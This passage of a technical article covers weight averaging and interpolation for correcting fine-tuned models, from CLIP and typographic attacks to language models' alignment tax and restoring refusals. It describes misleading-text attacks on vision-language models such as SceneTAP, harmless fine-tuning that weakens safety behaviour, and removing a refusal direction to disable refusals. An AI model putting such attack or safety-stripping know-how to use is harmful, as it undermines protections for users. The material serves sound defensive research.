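| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | Traffic signs (MTSD) | 19.3 | 30.8 |
| Traffic signs (MTSD) | German traffic signs | 50.6 | 69.8 |

The two digit datasets share all their classes, and the satellite and traffic-sign pairs share some. Digits and clothing share none, though both datasets consist of small grey pictures that look similar, and the gains for that pair are small.

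Patching on EuroSAT lowered accuracy on RESISC45 by 1.3 points, the only loss among the eight pairs. The difference in the number of classes can't fully explain this loss. Training on EuroSAT's ten broad land types might make the model worse at the finer distinctions that RESISC45's 45 classes need, but patching on 43 German signs raised accuracy on MTSD's 235 kinds of sign by 11.5 points. Ilharco and colleagues don't know in advance which datasets will help each other. Their procedure chooses α using only the target task and ImageNet, so a developer who doesn't test the related task would not notice a loss there.

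Transfer was more striking in counting. Ilharco and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects. They patched the model on scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested it on scenes with 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy rose from 59% to over 99%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a point. Since 3 and 10 are outside the training range, the model had learned something about quantity beyond five separate categories. However, it only had to choose among 3, 7 and 10, which are far apart. A model that estimates quantity fairly well could pass this test without being able to tell seven objects from eight.

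Patching also helped CLIP answer questions about images. Ilharco and colleagues turned each question and candidate answer into a caption, and CLIP chose the best of 18. Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by 18 points, even though 87% of the test captions had never appeared in training. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than a point.

### Repairing the response to misleading notes

To fix the error with the cat and the pink note, Ilharco and colleagues needed many pictures with misleading text, so they made them from SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. On each photograph, a program printed the name of a scene it didn't show. The program varied the text's position, size, colour and font (Courier, Helvetica or Times), and outlined the letters to keep them visible. Fine-tuning then rewarded the model for naming the scene and penalised it for naming the printed word.

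To make the test photographs, in-house annotators wrote the name of one object on a sticky note, put the note on another object and took a picture. The 110 photographs included calipers labelled "ruler" and an artichoke labelled "pineapple". The text was handwritten, each picture centred on an object instead of a whole scene, and none of the objects or words matched a class in SUN397. For each photograph, the model had to choose between the real object and the written word.

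Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on these photographs by 41 points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The 41-point increase is a net gain of about 45 correct answers on 110 photographs, far too many to be luck. Larger CLIP models were more vulnerable to the notes before patching, but patching also helped them more.

The result shows that the repair extends to new objects and real handwriting, but it is weaker evidence about side effects. A model could learn to ignore printed words altogether, which would be a serious loss for someone who uses CLIP to find hateful memes. ImageNet accuracy is a poor check for this because recognising its objects rarely depends on reading.

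### Where the weakness stands in 2026

Recent defences mostly leave the weights alone and switch off the parts of CLIP that process text in images. The attention stage of each layer consists of several units, called heads, that run in parallel. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how text in an image reaches the class token, the vector that represents the whole picture. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to recover the printed word from that vector. Its accuracy was poor in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly, reaching over 99% by the last layer. Information about the real object built up gradually.

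They ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to the part of an image that contained text. They then switched off heads in that order, skipping any that didn't help, as long as accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. On Ilharco and colleagues' 110 photographs, accuracy rose by 14.6 to 21.8 points across five models, to between 69% and 76%. The method also worked on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin cancer. Misleading text had lowered that model's accuracy by up to 22 points, and the method recovered up to 19.

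Liu and colleagues chose the heads differently, without labelled pictures. Their five CLIP models averaged 55.1% on the 110 photographs with no defence and 71.6% with the better of their two methods, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.4 points. A further version, which switches a head off only when its output is unusually large for the given image, scored 70.5% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.3 points. The best average in their comparison was 72.2%, taken from Hufe and colleagues' own figures, so even well-defended models got more than a quarter of the photographs wrong.

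These gains are smaller than PAINT's 41 points, but they come from different CLIP models trained on other data. Neither team compared its method with PAINT, so it is unclear which approach works better. Switching off heads needs no fine-tuning and is easy to undo. However, it deliberately impairs the model's ability to read, and Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of recognising it.

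The weakness also carries over to larger systems, because many chatbots that accept pictures use a CLIP encoder. These chatbots often take in the vectors for the separate tiles of the image as well as the class token. Hufe and colleagues' defence protects only the class token, so misleading text can still affect the chatbot through the tile vectors. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting the attention of text-reading parts in such systems substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. Attacks have also improved. *Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to write misleading text and place it where it looks natural in a scene. It has fooled leading models in physical settings.

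### Birds and clothes

Two results from 2026 use newer models than those Ilharco and colleagues patched. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on pictures and names of 200 bird species. They then tested it on 348 other kinds of bird from a different collection.

| α | The 200 species in training | The 348 other birds |
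|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the target by 2.2 points but lowered it on the other birds by 11.4 points. At α = 0.5, the model regained almost all of that loss and did slightly better on the target than the fine-tuned model. At α = 0.25, it beat the original on both sets. When the training captions also described each bird's appearance, α = 0.5 raised accuracy on the other birds from 76.0% to 82.0%, again with no loss on the target.

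Unlike Ilharco and colleagues, Onda and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the image encoder and averaged both. A model can therefore stay usable for new classes without freezing the text encoder, as long as the text encoder remains part of the model. They ran each version once, on one model. They present the averaging as a check on whether the damage was reversible, and in this case it largely was.

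The fashion-search model *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* combines averaging with gentler fine-tuning. Its developers trained it on about 400,000 pairs of product pictures and descriptions, and penalized it for moving any picture's embedding away from the original model's. They then averaged the original and fine-tuned weights with α = 0.4. The table gives recall at 10, the percentage of relevant products that appear among the first ten results.

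| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Average (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own catalogue, long queries | 67.9 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Own catalogue, short queries | 66.0 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Fashion200k, an outside collection | 26.1 | 24.8 | 28.6 |
| H&M catalogue | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.6 |

The averaged model beat both endpoints on all four tests. On short queries, fine-tuning alone did not improve results, but averaging added almost 8 points. Any α between 0.3 and 0.6 would have beaten every competing model the developers tried, though they chose α using these same tests.

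The claim that the averaged model beats competitors is weaker for Fashion200k. The rival Marqo-fashionSigLIP led by 2.7 points on that collection's published labels. The developers argued that these labels were faulty because they usually count only one picture as correct, even when many similar products match the query. They had an AI model regrade over 100,000 results, and their model then led by 0.3 points. Under the same grades, it had a much larger lead over the two models it averages: 2.5 points over the original and 3.8 over the fine-tuned model.

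## Why does averaging two sets of weights work at all?

The averaged models in these experiments were often better than both of the models they came from, yet nothing about neural networks guarantees that an average will be any good. Take a network with one input and two weights, which computes

f(x) = a·b·x

The weights (a, b) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give 2x, but their midpoint is (0, 0), which gives 0 for every input. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) also both give 2x. Their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25x, which is closer but still wrong.

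Averaging fails here because different weights can compute the same function. In large networks too, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the output. A unit that detects fur in one network may therefore be in the same position as a unit that detects wheels in another, and averaging blends the two.

The error is small if the weights have not moved far. Suppose fine-tuning changes a by δ and b by ε. The interpolated network then multiplies x by

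(a + αδ)(b + αε) = (1 − α)·ab + α·(a + δ)(b + ε) − α(1 − α)·δε

The first two terms are the average of the two networks' outputs, and the last term is the error. Between (1, 2) and (−1, −2), δε is 8, so the error at the midpoint is −2, which cancels the whole output. If each weight had moved by only 0.01, the error would never exceed 0.000025 in magnitude.

### Shared training history

Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. (A "mode" here is a set of weights at which training has reached a low loss.) Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how far a pair of networks is from this with the height of the barrier between them:

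max over α of E((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

where E is the error rate. They counted a barrier of less than 2 percentage points as none.

Frankle and colleagues gave two copies of an image classifier the same random starting weights and trained both on the same pictures, but shuffled and cropped the pictures differently for each copy. For every network except the smallest, error rose to the level of random guessing on the straight line between the two copies' weights. This rise in error is called a barrier. They then trained a single network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20, a small network, needed to share only the first 3% of its training for the barrier to disappear, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed to share 20%. The result isn't explained by later copies having less time to drift apart, because the barriers were the same when the copies of two networks were given a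 full-length training run after the split.

A fine-tuned model shares all of the original's training, so we would expect no barrier between the two. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* by fine-tuning an ImageNet model twice on the same new task. They did this for several tasks, including chest X-rays and quick drawings. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, but a clear one between two models trained from the same random weights.

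The fine-tuned models' weights were also closer together. On clip art, the Euclidean distance between them was 178, compared with 822 for the pair that started from random weights. On X-rays, the distance was 200 for the fine-tuned pair and only 255 for the other, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the barriers. The fine-tuned models responded to images in similar ways. On X-rays, the similarity of their first layers was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.002 for the other pair.

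Neyshabur and colleagues joined two fine-tuned models, whereas WiSE-FT and PAINT join a fine-tuned model to its original. Wortsman and colleagues could test that line directly because CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning. On ImageNet and all five variants, they found at every α that

Acc(θ_α) ≥ (1 − α)·Acc(θ₀) + α·Acc(θ₁)

where θ_α stands for the interpolated weights. This is a more useful standard for corrections than linear mode connectivity. A model that starts at 48% on handwritten digits can't have high accuracy all along the line, but it can do better than a random choice between the two endpoints.

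Shared training is the easiest way to avoid a barrier, but aligning the two networks before averaging can also work. In the toy network, flipping both signs turns (−1, −2) into (1, 2) without changing the output, and this removes the barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes this kind of alignment as the other common setting in which linear connections appear. Results for large models conflict. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports meaningful interpolation between independently trained transformers with up to about a billion parameters, after a learned alignment of both models. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports no linear connection between fully retrained models on ImageNet or on large text collections, despite an extensive search over orderings of the attention heads. Learned alignment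 may be the better search method. A developer who corrects a model by fine-tuning doesn't need to align anything, because the fine-tuned copy starts with its units in the same order as the original's.

### When averaging weights is exactly averaging outputs

If fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer, as in the simplest version of WiSE-FT, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. This is true however far apart the two sets of weights are, and whether or not they share a training history. If both models give the correct class the highest score, the averaged model does too.

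The averaged model also can't have an unexpectedly high loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is a convex function of the scores: its value at an average of two sets of scores is never higher than the average of its two values. It follows that

L(θ_α) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ₀) + αL(θ₁)

This proof doesn't extend to the whole network. Changes in two layers multiply each other, as those in a and b do, and non-linear functions transform the result along the way. For a small enough weight difference Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, however, a first-order approximation gives nearly the same result:

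f(x; θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + α∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ

The output then moves in proportion to α, so averaging the weights is approximately the same as averaging the outputs.

### Most of the gain for a quarter of the damage

This explains why an average of two good models can be good, but not why PAINT could get most of the improvement on a target task while reducing ImageNet accuracy so little. To explain that, we have to compare how the two losses change along the line between the two sets of weights.

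Let R be the loss on the retained tasks. Close to the original weights,

R(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ R(θ₀) + α∇R(θ₀)·Δ + ½α²ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction. If the original model is at a minimum of R, the gradient ∇R(θ₀) is zero, so the middle term disappears. The damage is then ½α²ΔᵀHΔ, which is α² times the damage at α = 1.

Let T(α) be the loss on the target task, and suppose that it is quadratic along the line with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights. Then T(α) = T(1) + c(1 − α)² for some positive constant c. The gain so far is T(0) − T(α) = c[1 − (1 − α)²], and the full gain is c. As shares of their values at α = 1, the gain and the damage are:

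| α | Gain, 1 − (1 − α)² | Damage, α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The retained loss is flat near the original weights, so the first steps away from them barely raise it. The last steps toward the fine-tuned weights barely lower the target loss, which is flat in that region.

One can also work out the best α. If full fine-tuning would lower the target loss by G and raise the retained loss by D, the net benefit is G(2α − α²) − Dα², which is largest at

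α = G / (G + D)

The best α is 0.5 if fine-tuning does as much harm as good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much good as harm. If fine-tuning does any harm, the best α is below 1.

Ilharco and colleagues' results for handwritten digits roughly fit the formula for ImageNet accuracy but not for digit accuracy. ImageNet accuracy fell by 1.0 point at α = 0.25, by 3.4 points at α = 0.5 and by more than 13 points at α = 1. The formula predicts that the damage quadruples each time α doubles, which is roughly what happened. But about 93% of the gain in digit accuracy came by α = 0.25, whereas the formula predicts 44%. This is probably because the formula describes loss rather than accuracy. An image counts as correct as soon as the right class scores slightly higher than the others, so accuracy can be near its maximum while the loss is still falling.

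### Where the approximation breaks

The original model may not be at a minimum of the loss on the retained tasks. Long pretraining makes the gradient of the pretraining loss small, but CLIP wasn't trained on retained tasks such as ImageNet classification. If the gradient of the loss on those tasks isn't zero, the change in loss includes a term proportional to α. Even a small α can then noticeably raise the loss if the term is positive, while a negative term means the retained tasks improve at first.

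The bird experiment looks like the second case. Accuracy on the 348 birds outside the training set rose by 0.7 points at α = 0.25, then fell below the original's by 0.6 points at α = 0.5, 4.8 at α = 0.75 and 11.3 at α = 1. Fitting a curve with a linear and a quadratic term to the results at α = 0.5 and α = 1 gives an accuracy loss of 20.2α² − 8.9α. The curve is also close to the two results that were not used in the fit, with a gain of 1.0 point at α = 0.25 and a loss of 4.7 points at α = 0.75. This is one model and one run, but the quadratic approximation works surprisingly well there once it includes the gradient.

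The fine-tuned model may not be at a minimum for the target either. WiSE-FT's accuracy on new ImageNet pictures peaked well before α = 1. The opposite happens if the developer penalises movement away from the original during fine-tuning, since training then stops short of the target's minimum. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, gives a bound that covers these cases. For a single task it becomes

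T(α) − T(1) ≤ ½(1 − α)²ΔᵀH₁Δ + g(1 − α)‖Δ‖ + (ρ/6)(1 − α)³‖Δ‖³

H₁ is the Hessian of the target loss at the fine-tuned weights, g bounds the size of the gradient there, and ρ bounds how quickly the curvature changes. The first term is the (1 − α)² term from the derivation above. The gradient term matters most very close to the fine-tuned weights and the cubic term matters most far away, so the simple formula is most accurate at distances in between.

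Large updates can also take the model out of the region where a quadratic describes the retained loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining language models with 60 million parameters and fine-tuning them on computer code. They calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ from the weight difference and compared it with the measured increase in pretraining loss. The two were close when the fine-tuning learning rate was small. With higher learning rates or longer pretraining, the formula usually overestimated the increase.

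Averaging may work less well if the prediction overestimates the loss. If the loss rises as predicted at first and then levels off, the halfway model already has more than a quarter of the final increase in loss.

Curvature does seem to matter in practice. Watts and colleagues also pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. This reduced the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned models pretrained with and without the method to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with it and 0.5 without it. Applying the method late in the training of a one-billion-parameter model reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but didn't help after fine-tuning on music data.

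Curvature is harder to use for predicting which models will average well. In a small transformer experiment with three random seeds, Moayedikia found that a curvature-based measure tracked the damage from merging no better than plain distance between the weights. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) describes the theory as fragmented and still well behind practice.

### Flat regions and cliffs

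The direction of the update matters as well as its length. *PLATE* (2026) shows that near a well-trained minimum, moving the weights by a distance r raises the loss on the old task by at most ½λr² plus a cubic term, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Moving the same distance in most directions raises the loss by much less than this limit.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, changed the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in different directions and compared the effects. When they added random noise to the weights, scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety stayed the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. In the worst direction they could find, even a very small step destroyed these abilities.

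Fine-tuning directions fell between the two. The direction from one official version of Qwen2.5-7B to another behaved much like random noise. A direction from fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset had a narrower safe region. The model quickly lost its safety behaviour but kept its other abilities along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful requests.

A flat region with a sharp drop at its edge has different consequences from damage proportional to α². Averaging within the region does not harm the retained tasks, and a fine-tuned model just beyond the edge could recover completely with a slightly smaller α. But Chen and colleagues saw this shape only when they marked each answer right or wrong. The curves were smooth when they scored the probabilities that the model assigned to answers. A model can therefore lose confidence in its answers well before its benchmark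 score drops.

### Can small changes predict what a model will forget?

A model gets a fact right when its margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong answer, is positive. Suppose the original model's margin on a fact is m and full fine-tuning would lower it by d. If the drop is proportional to α, the fine-tuned model's weight in the average, the averaged model still gets the fact right as long as αd < m. An equal average would then keep every fact for which d < 2m.

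Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied how reliable such linear reasoning is. They fine-tuned language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with LoRA and measured how the margins responded to small changes in the weights. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of other small changes with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998.

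Five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact required a change about 18 times larger than any used to validate the linear model. The calculation with m and d is therefore least reliable for the facts that fine-tuning is most likely to erase.

The linear model still identified some safe facts. Su and Zhang measured how much each margin's response to small changes shifted during a reference run. They counted a fact as safe if this shift, converted to the margin's units, was smaller than the margin's distance from a boundary near zero. About 31% of eligible facts qualified, and the models forgot none of them in 44,976 checks. Most of the other facts survived too, so the test is very cautious. It also applies only to plain stochastic gradient descent over short runs of 40 or 80 steps.

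### Why larger models suit averaging

PAINT worked better on larger CLIP models, whose weights and embeddings changed less during fine-tuning. A simple sum shows why more weights can help. Suppose an output adds up n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and every input for the target example equals 1. The smallest update that raises this output by 1 adds 1/n to every weight. For an unrelated example whose inputs are randomly +1 or −1, these additions mostly cancel, so the output changes by only about 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 weights and 0.01 with 10,000.

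Real networks are not simple sums, but smaller weight changes also shrink the products of changes that spoiled the toy network's average. Chen and colleagues also found wider safe regions in larger models. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, scores declined smoothly with no clear flat region.

Size may not help if the larger model also trains for much longer. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose steadily as they pretrained a model of fixed size on more text, which made the model more fragile.

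### Models that rely on different cues

Some corrections require a model to stop using one cue and start using another, as when CLIP has to identify the object and ignore the note attached to it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studied such changes by adding a small box to photographs, whose position gave away the correct class. A model trained on these pictures relied on the box, and a model trained on ordinary pictures relied on the object. A curved path of low loss joined the two models, but loss rose along the straight line between them, even after the researchers reordered the units to match.

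They then fine-tuned models that relied on the box, using pictures without it. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original, but it still relied on the box. In one test, 60% of the original training pictures had a box. After fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures, the model classified 75.7% of clean test pictures correctly. When they put a box in a random position, accuracy fell to 23.6%. When they replaced the photograph and left the box where it was, the model chose the class that the box indicated 83.4% of the time.

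Lubana and colleagues got much better results by deliberately creating a barrier. They added one term to the loss that penalized any low-loss straight line between the new model and the original, and another that made the new model's internal responses similar with and without the box. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%, close to the 74.1% on clean pictures. A developer couldn't safely average this model with the original, because the method makes the models in between perform badly.

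They conjecture that if two models have a loss barrier between them that no reordering of neurons removes, the models must rely on different cues. The reverse doesn't hold, because two last layers can read different cues from the same encoder and, by the proof for the last layer, still have no loss barrier between them. PAINT also made CLIP much less sensitive to misleading notes, so averaging can work for at least some changes of cue. That change may have been easier because CLIP could already recognise the objects.

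In language models, barriers can appear even without data designed to produce them. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the last layer. They scored similarly on ordinary test sentences but fell into two groups, with barriers between the groups and good connections within them.

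One group relied heavily on shared words, and tended to accept that "the dog was scared by the cat" follows from "the dog scared the cat". The other group was more sensitive to sentence structure. This contradicts the simple picture from image models, in which fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights always leads to the same connected region. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning. With further training, some models near the boundary moved into the better group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly separated from the other group.

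## Does weight interpolation work on language models?

CLIP classifies an image in one step, by picking the caption with the highest score. A language model writes an answer one word or word-part at a time, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. A small early error can make the rest of the answer wrong, so averaging the weights of two models that write well might produce a model that doesn't.

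Averaging has nevertheless worked on language models in several settings. The two models are usually more closely related than the original CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. The first endpoint, θ₀, is usually an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during fine-tuning) or a model that already follows instructions, and rarely the raw pretrained model. The mixing coefficient α is still the share of the later model.

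### Several attempts at one problem

A language model normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Sampling many answers is useful if there is some way to recognise a good one, such as running a program against tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

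pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score on a test set is the average over its problems, and it depends on how the success rates are spread. Take two invented models and two problems:

| | p on problem 1 | p on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Model B is better if it gets one attempt and much worse if it gets four. Extra attempts don't help on the problem it always solves, and it has only a 34% chance of solving the other problem at least once in four attempts.

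For two attempts, the effect of the spread is exact:

average pass@2 = 1 − [(1 − p̄)² + Var(p)]

where p̄ is the average success rate and Var(p) is its variance across problems. For more attempts, raising the bracket to the power k/2 gives an upper limit on average pass@k. A model can therefore improve by solving more problems on average, or by having fewer problems on which it nearly always fails.

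### Restoring variety in mathematical reasoning

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning turns models like A into models like B. They worked mainly with two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and fine-tuned each for ten passes through 30,000 reworded questions with worked solutions. The questions came from two collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They estimated p by sampling 100 solutions to every test problem.

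As fine-tuning went on, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Success rates on individual problems moved towards 0 or 1. The solutions also became more alike, with fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic steps, and more similar wording. A model that always follows the same line of reasoning solves a problem either every time or never, depending on whether that reasoning is right.

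A developer would normally have to choose between an early checkpoint with varied answers and a late one with better single answers. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of the late checkpoint with those of the early one, saved after the first pass through the data. Over a range of α, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. With α fixed at 0.5, both measures kept improving as the late checkpoint was taken from later in training.

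An easier way to get varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. This raised pass@k but lowered pass@1, because many of the unlikely words were mistakes. At every temperature, pass@k stayed below that of the final averaged model. In terms of the formula, a higher temperature reduced the variance but also lowered the average, while averaging the weights improved both.

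Pass@k assumes that someone can always spot the correct answer. In practice, a user might take the most common answer or have a second model score the solutions, so results from these methods are more useful for deciding whether to average weights. With this kind of selection, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the last fine-tuned checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and the gap widened with the number of samples.

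Averaging also helped with reinforcement learning, which often follows supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, the model samples its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Dang and colleagues used another 30,000 reworded questions and rewarded correct final answers. Starting from the averaged model led to a higher pass@1 with less data than starting from the last checkpoint. It also beat starting from the early checkpoint with the highest pass@4.

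A model learns little from problems for which it never samples a correct solution, so variety at the start matters. Dang and colleagues also proved a stronger claim for a simplified model that chooses among K equally good strategies and one bad one. Standard reinforcement learning ends with a single strategy. If a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and training converges, the final probabilities p* of the good strategies satisfy

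p*(i) / Σⱼ p*(j) = p₀(i) / Σⱼ p₀(j)

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities and the sums run over the good strategies. Reinforcement learning then removes the bad strategy but leaves the proportions among the good ones as they were. A strategy that fine-tuning has almost eliminated stays rare.

These results come from small models and mathematics problems. The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming and tested on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Long fine-tuning slowed the growth of pass@k but did not reverse it. Averaging the last checkpoint with one from the third of five training passes also improved both measures, though 30 problems are too few to estimate the size of the gain well.

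### Abilities lost in preference training

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it to give answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on human judgements to score answers, then train the chatbot to get higher scores. This can damage the chatbot's other abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how preference training affected the other abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first taught the model to follow instructions and used this version as the first endpoint for averaging. In each round of preference training, they sampled 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the answer with the highest reward for each prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Reward rose from round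 to round, while reading comprehension and translation from French got worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

The researchers compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on the size of the weight changes, LoRA, training the model to imitate an earlier version of itself, and a moving average. Every method recovered some ability but lowered the reward somewhat. For a given reward, plain averaging kept more ability than nearly all the other methods. It also beat mixing pretraining text back into the training data on two of the three kinds of task, even though that method used up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

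Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, at which they found less forgetting and no loss of reward. By their formula, this model keeps only a fifth of the weight changes from preference training. They based this recommendation on a few models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so other developers would benefit from testing several values.

They explain the gain with a simple model of features, the properties of an input that a network uses to reach its answer. Suppose that two models for the same task each use n features, that they have nₒ of these in common, and that each feature fails with probability q. The accuracy of one model is then F((1 − q)√n), where F is an increasing function, and the accuracy of the averaged model is

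F((1 − q)·√2·n / √(n + nₒ))

If the two models share no features, this becomes F((1 − q)√(2n)), so the averaged model does as well as a single model with twice as many features. Averaging gives no gain if the models share all their features. The advantage also disappears if the two tasks are unrelated, because one model's features don't help with the other's task.

Lin and colleagues reasoned that the early layers of a language model, which represent words, serve both conversation and translation, so averaging should help most there. They tested this by averaging only layers 1 to 8 of the 26 and leaving the rest as they were after preference training. This raised both the reward and the scores on the language tasks. They then gave the early, middle and late layers separate mixing coefficients and chose these to maximise reward for a given average α. With an average α of 0.2, this version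 produced small gains on two finished chatbots:

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.3 | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much, but none of the scores fell.

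Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models, used this kind of averaging on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model it released in July 2025. The model had become worse at handling long texts during its later training. The developers averaged several checkpoints from preference training, then mixed the result with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long texts, giving the earlier one a weight of 0.1 (α = 0.9). According to Hugging Face's report, this brought the model's score on RULER, a test of long-text ability, back to the base model's level for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, without further training on long documents.

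### Can averaging restore refusals?

Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the data is harmless, and a company that adapts an open model to answer medical questions may not notice. The model from before fine-tuning still refuses, so averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model might restore the refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, first posted in December 2024, Hua Farn and colleagues found that merging the two sets of weights recovered much of the lost safety and also improved performance on the new task.

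Averaging can only help if the weights still contain what the model needs to refuse harmful requests. Evidence from other repair methods suggests that they do. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method that moves a fine-tuned model back towards its old behaviour on these requests in a few steps. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the restored and original models' losses on individual harmful requests had a correlation of 0.996 by the third step, although matching losses are only indirect evidence that a model will refuse. On ordinary instructions, the correlation rose only from 0.014 after fine-tuning to 0.460.

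*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had made two model families comply with harmful requests, and training on 10 safety examples reduced their compliance rate to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general benchmarks stayed broadly stable. Adding a fixed piece of text at the start of the answer also restored some refusals without changing the weights. That text contains no information about safety, so the fine-tuned model must have kept the relevant knowledge.

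This is a serious alternative to averaging. A developer with 50 suitable examples can repair refusals directly, whereas averaging also scales back everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* (2026) makes this objection to all methods that edit the weights after fine-tuning, and proposes a repair that leaves the weights unchanged. Averaging is most attractive to someone who has both sets of weights but no safety data.

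A more selective edit might avoid this drawback. Earlier research found a direction in chatbots' internal vectors that is tied to refusing, and showed that removing it from the weight matrices permanently disables refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) does the opposite by copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. In principle, this changes refusals and leaves the rest of the fine-tuning in place.

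### Subtracting what a model has learned

The formula θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) still produces a model when α is below 0 or above 1. A negative α moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model, and an α above 1 moves them past it.

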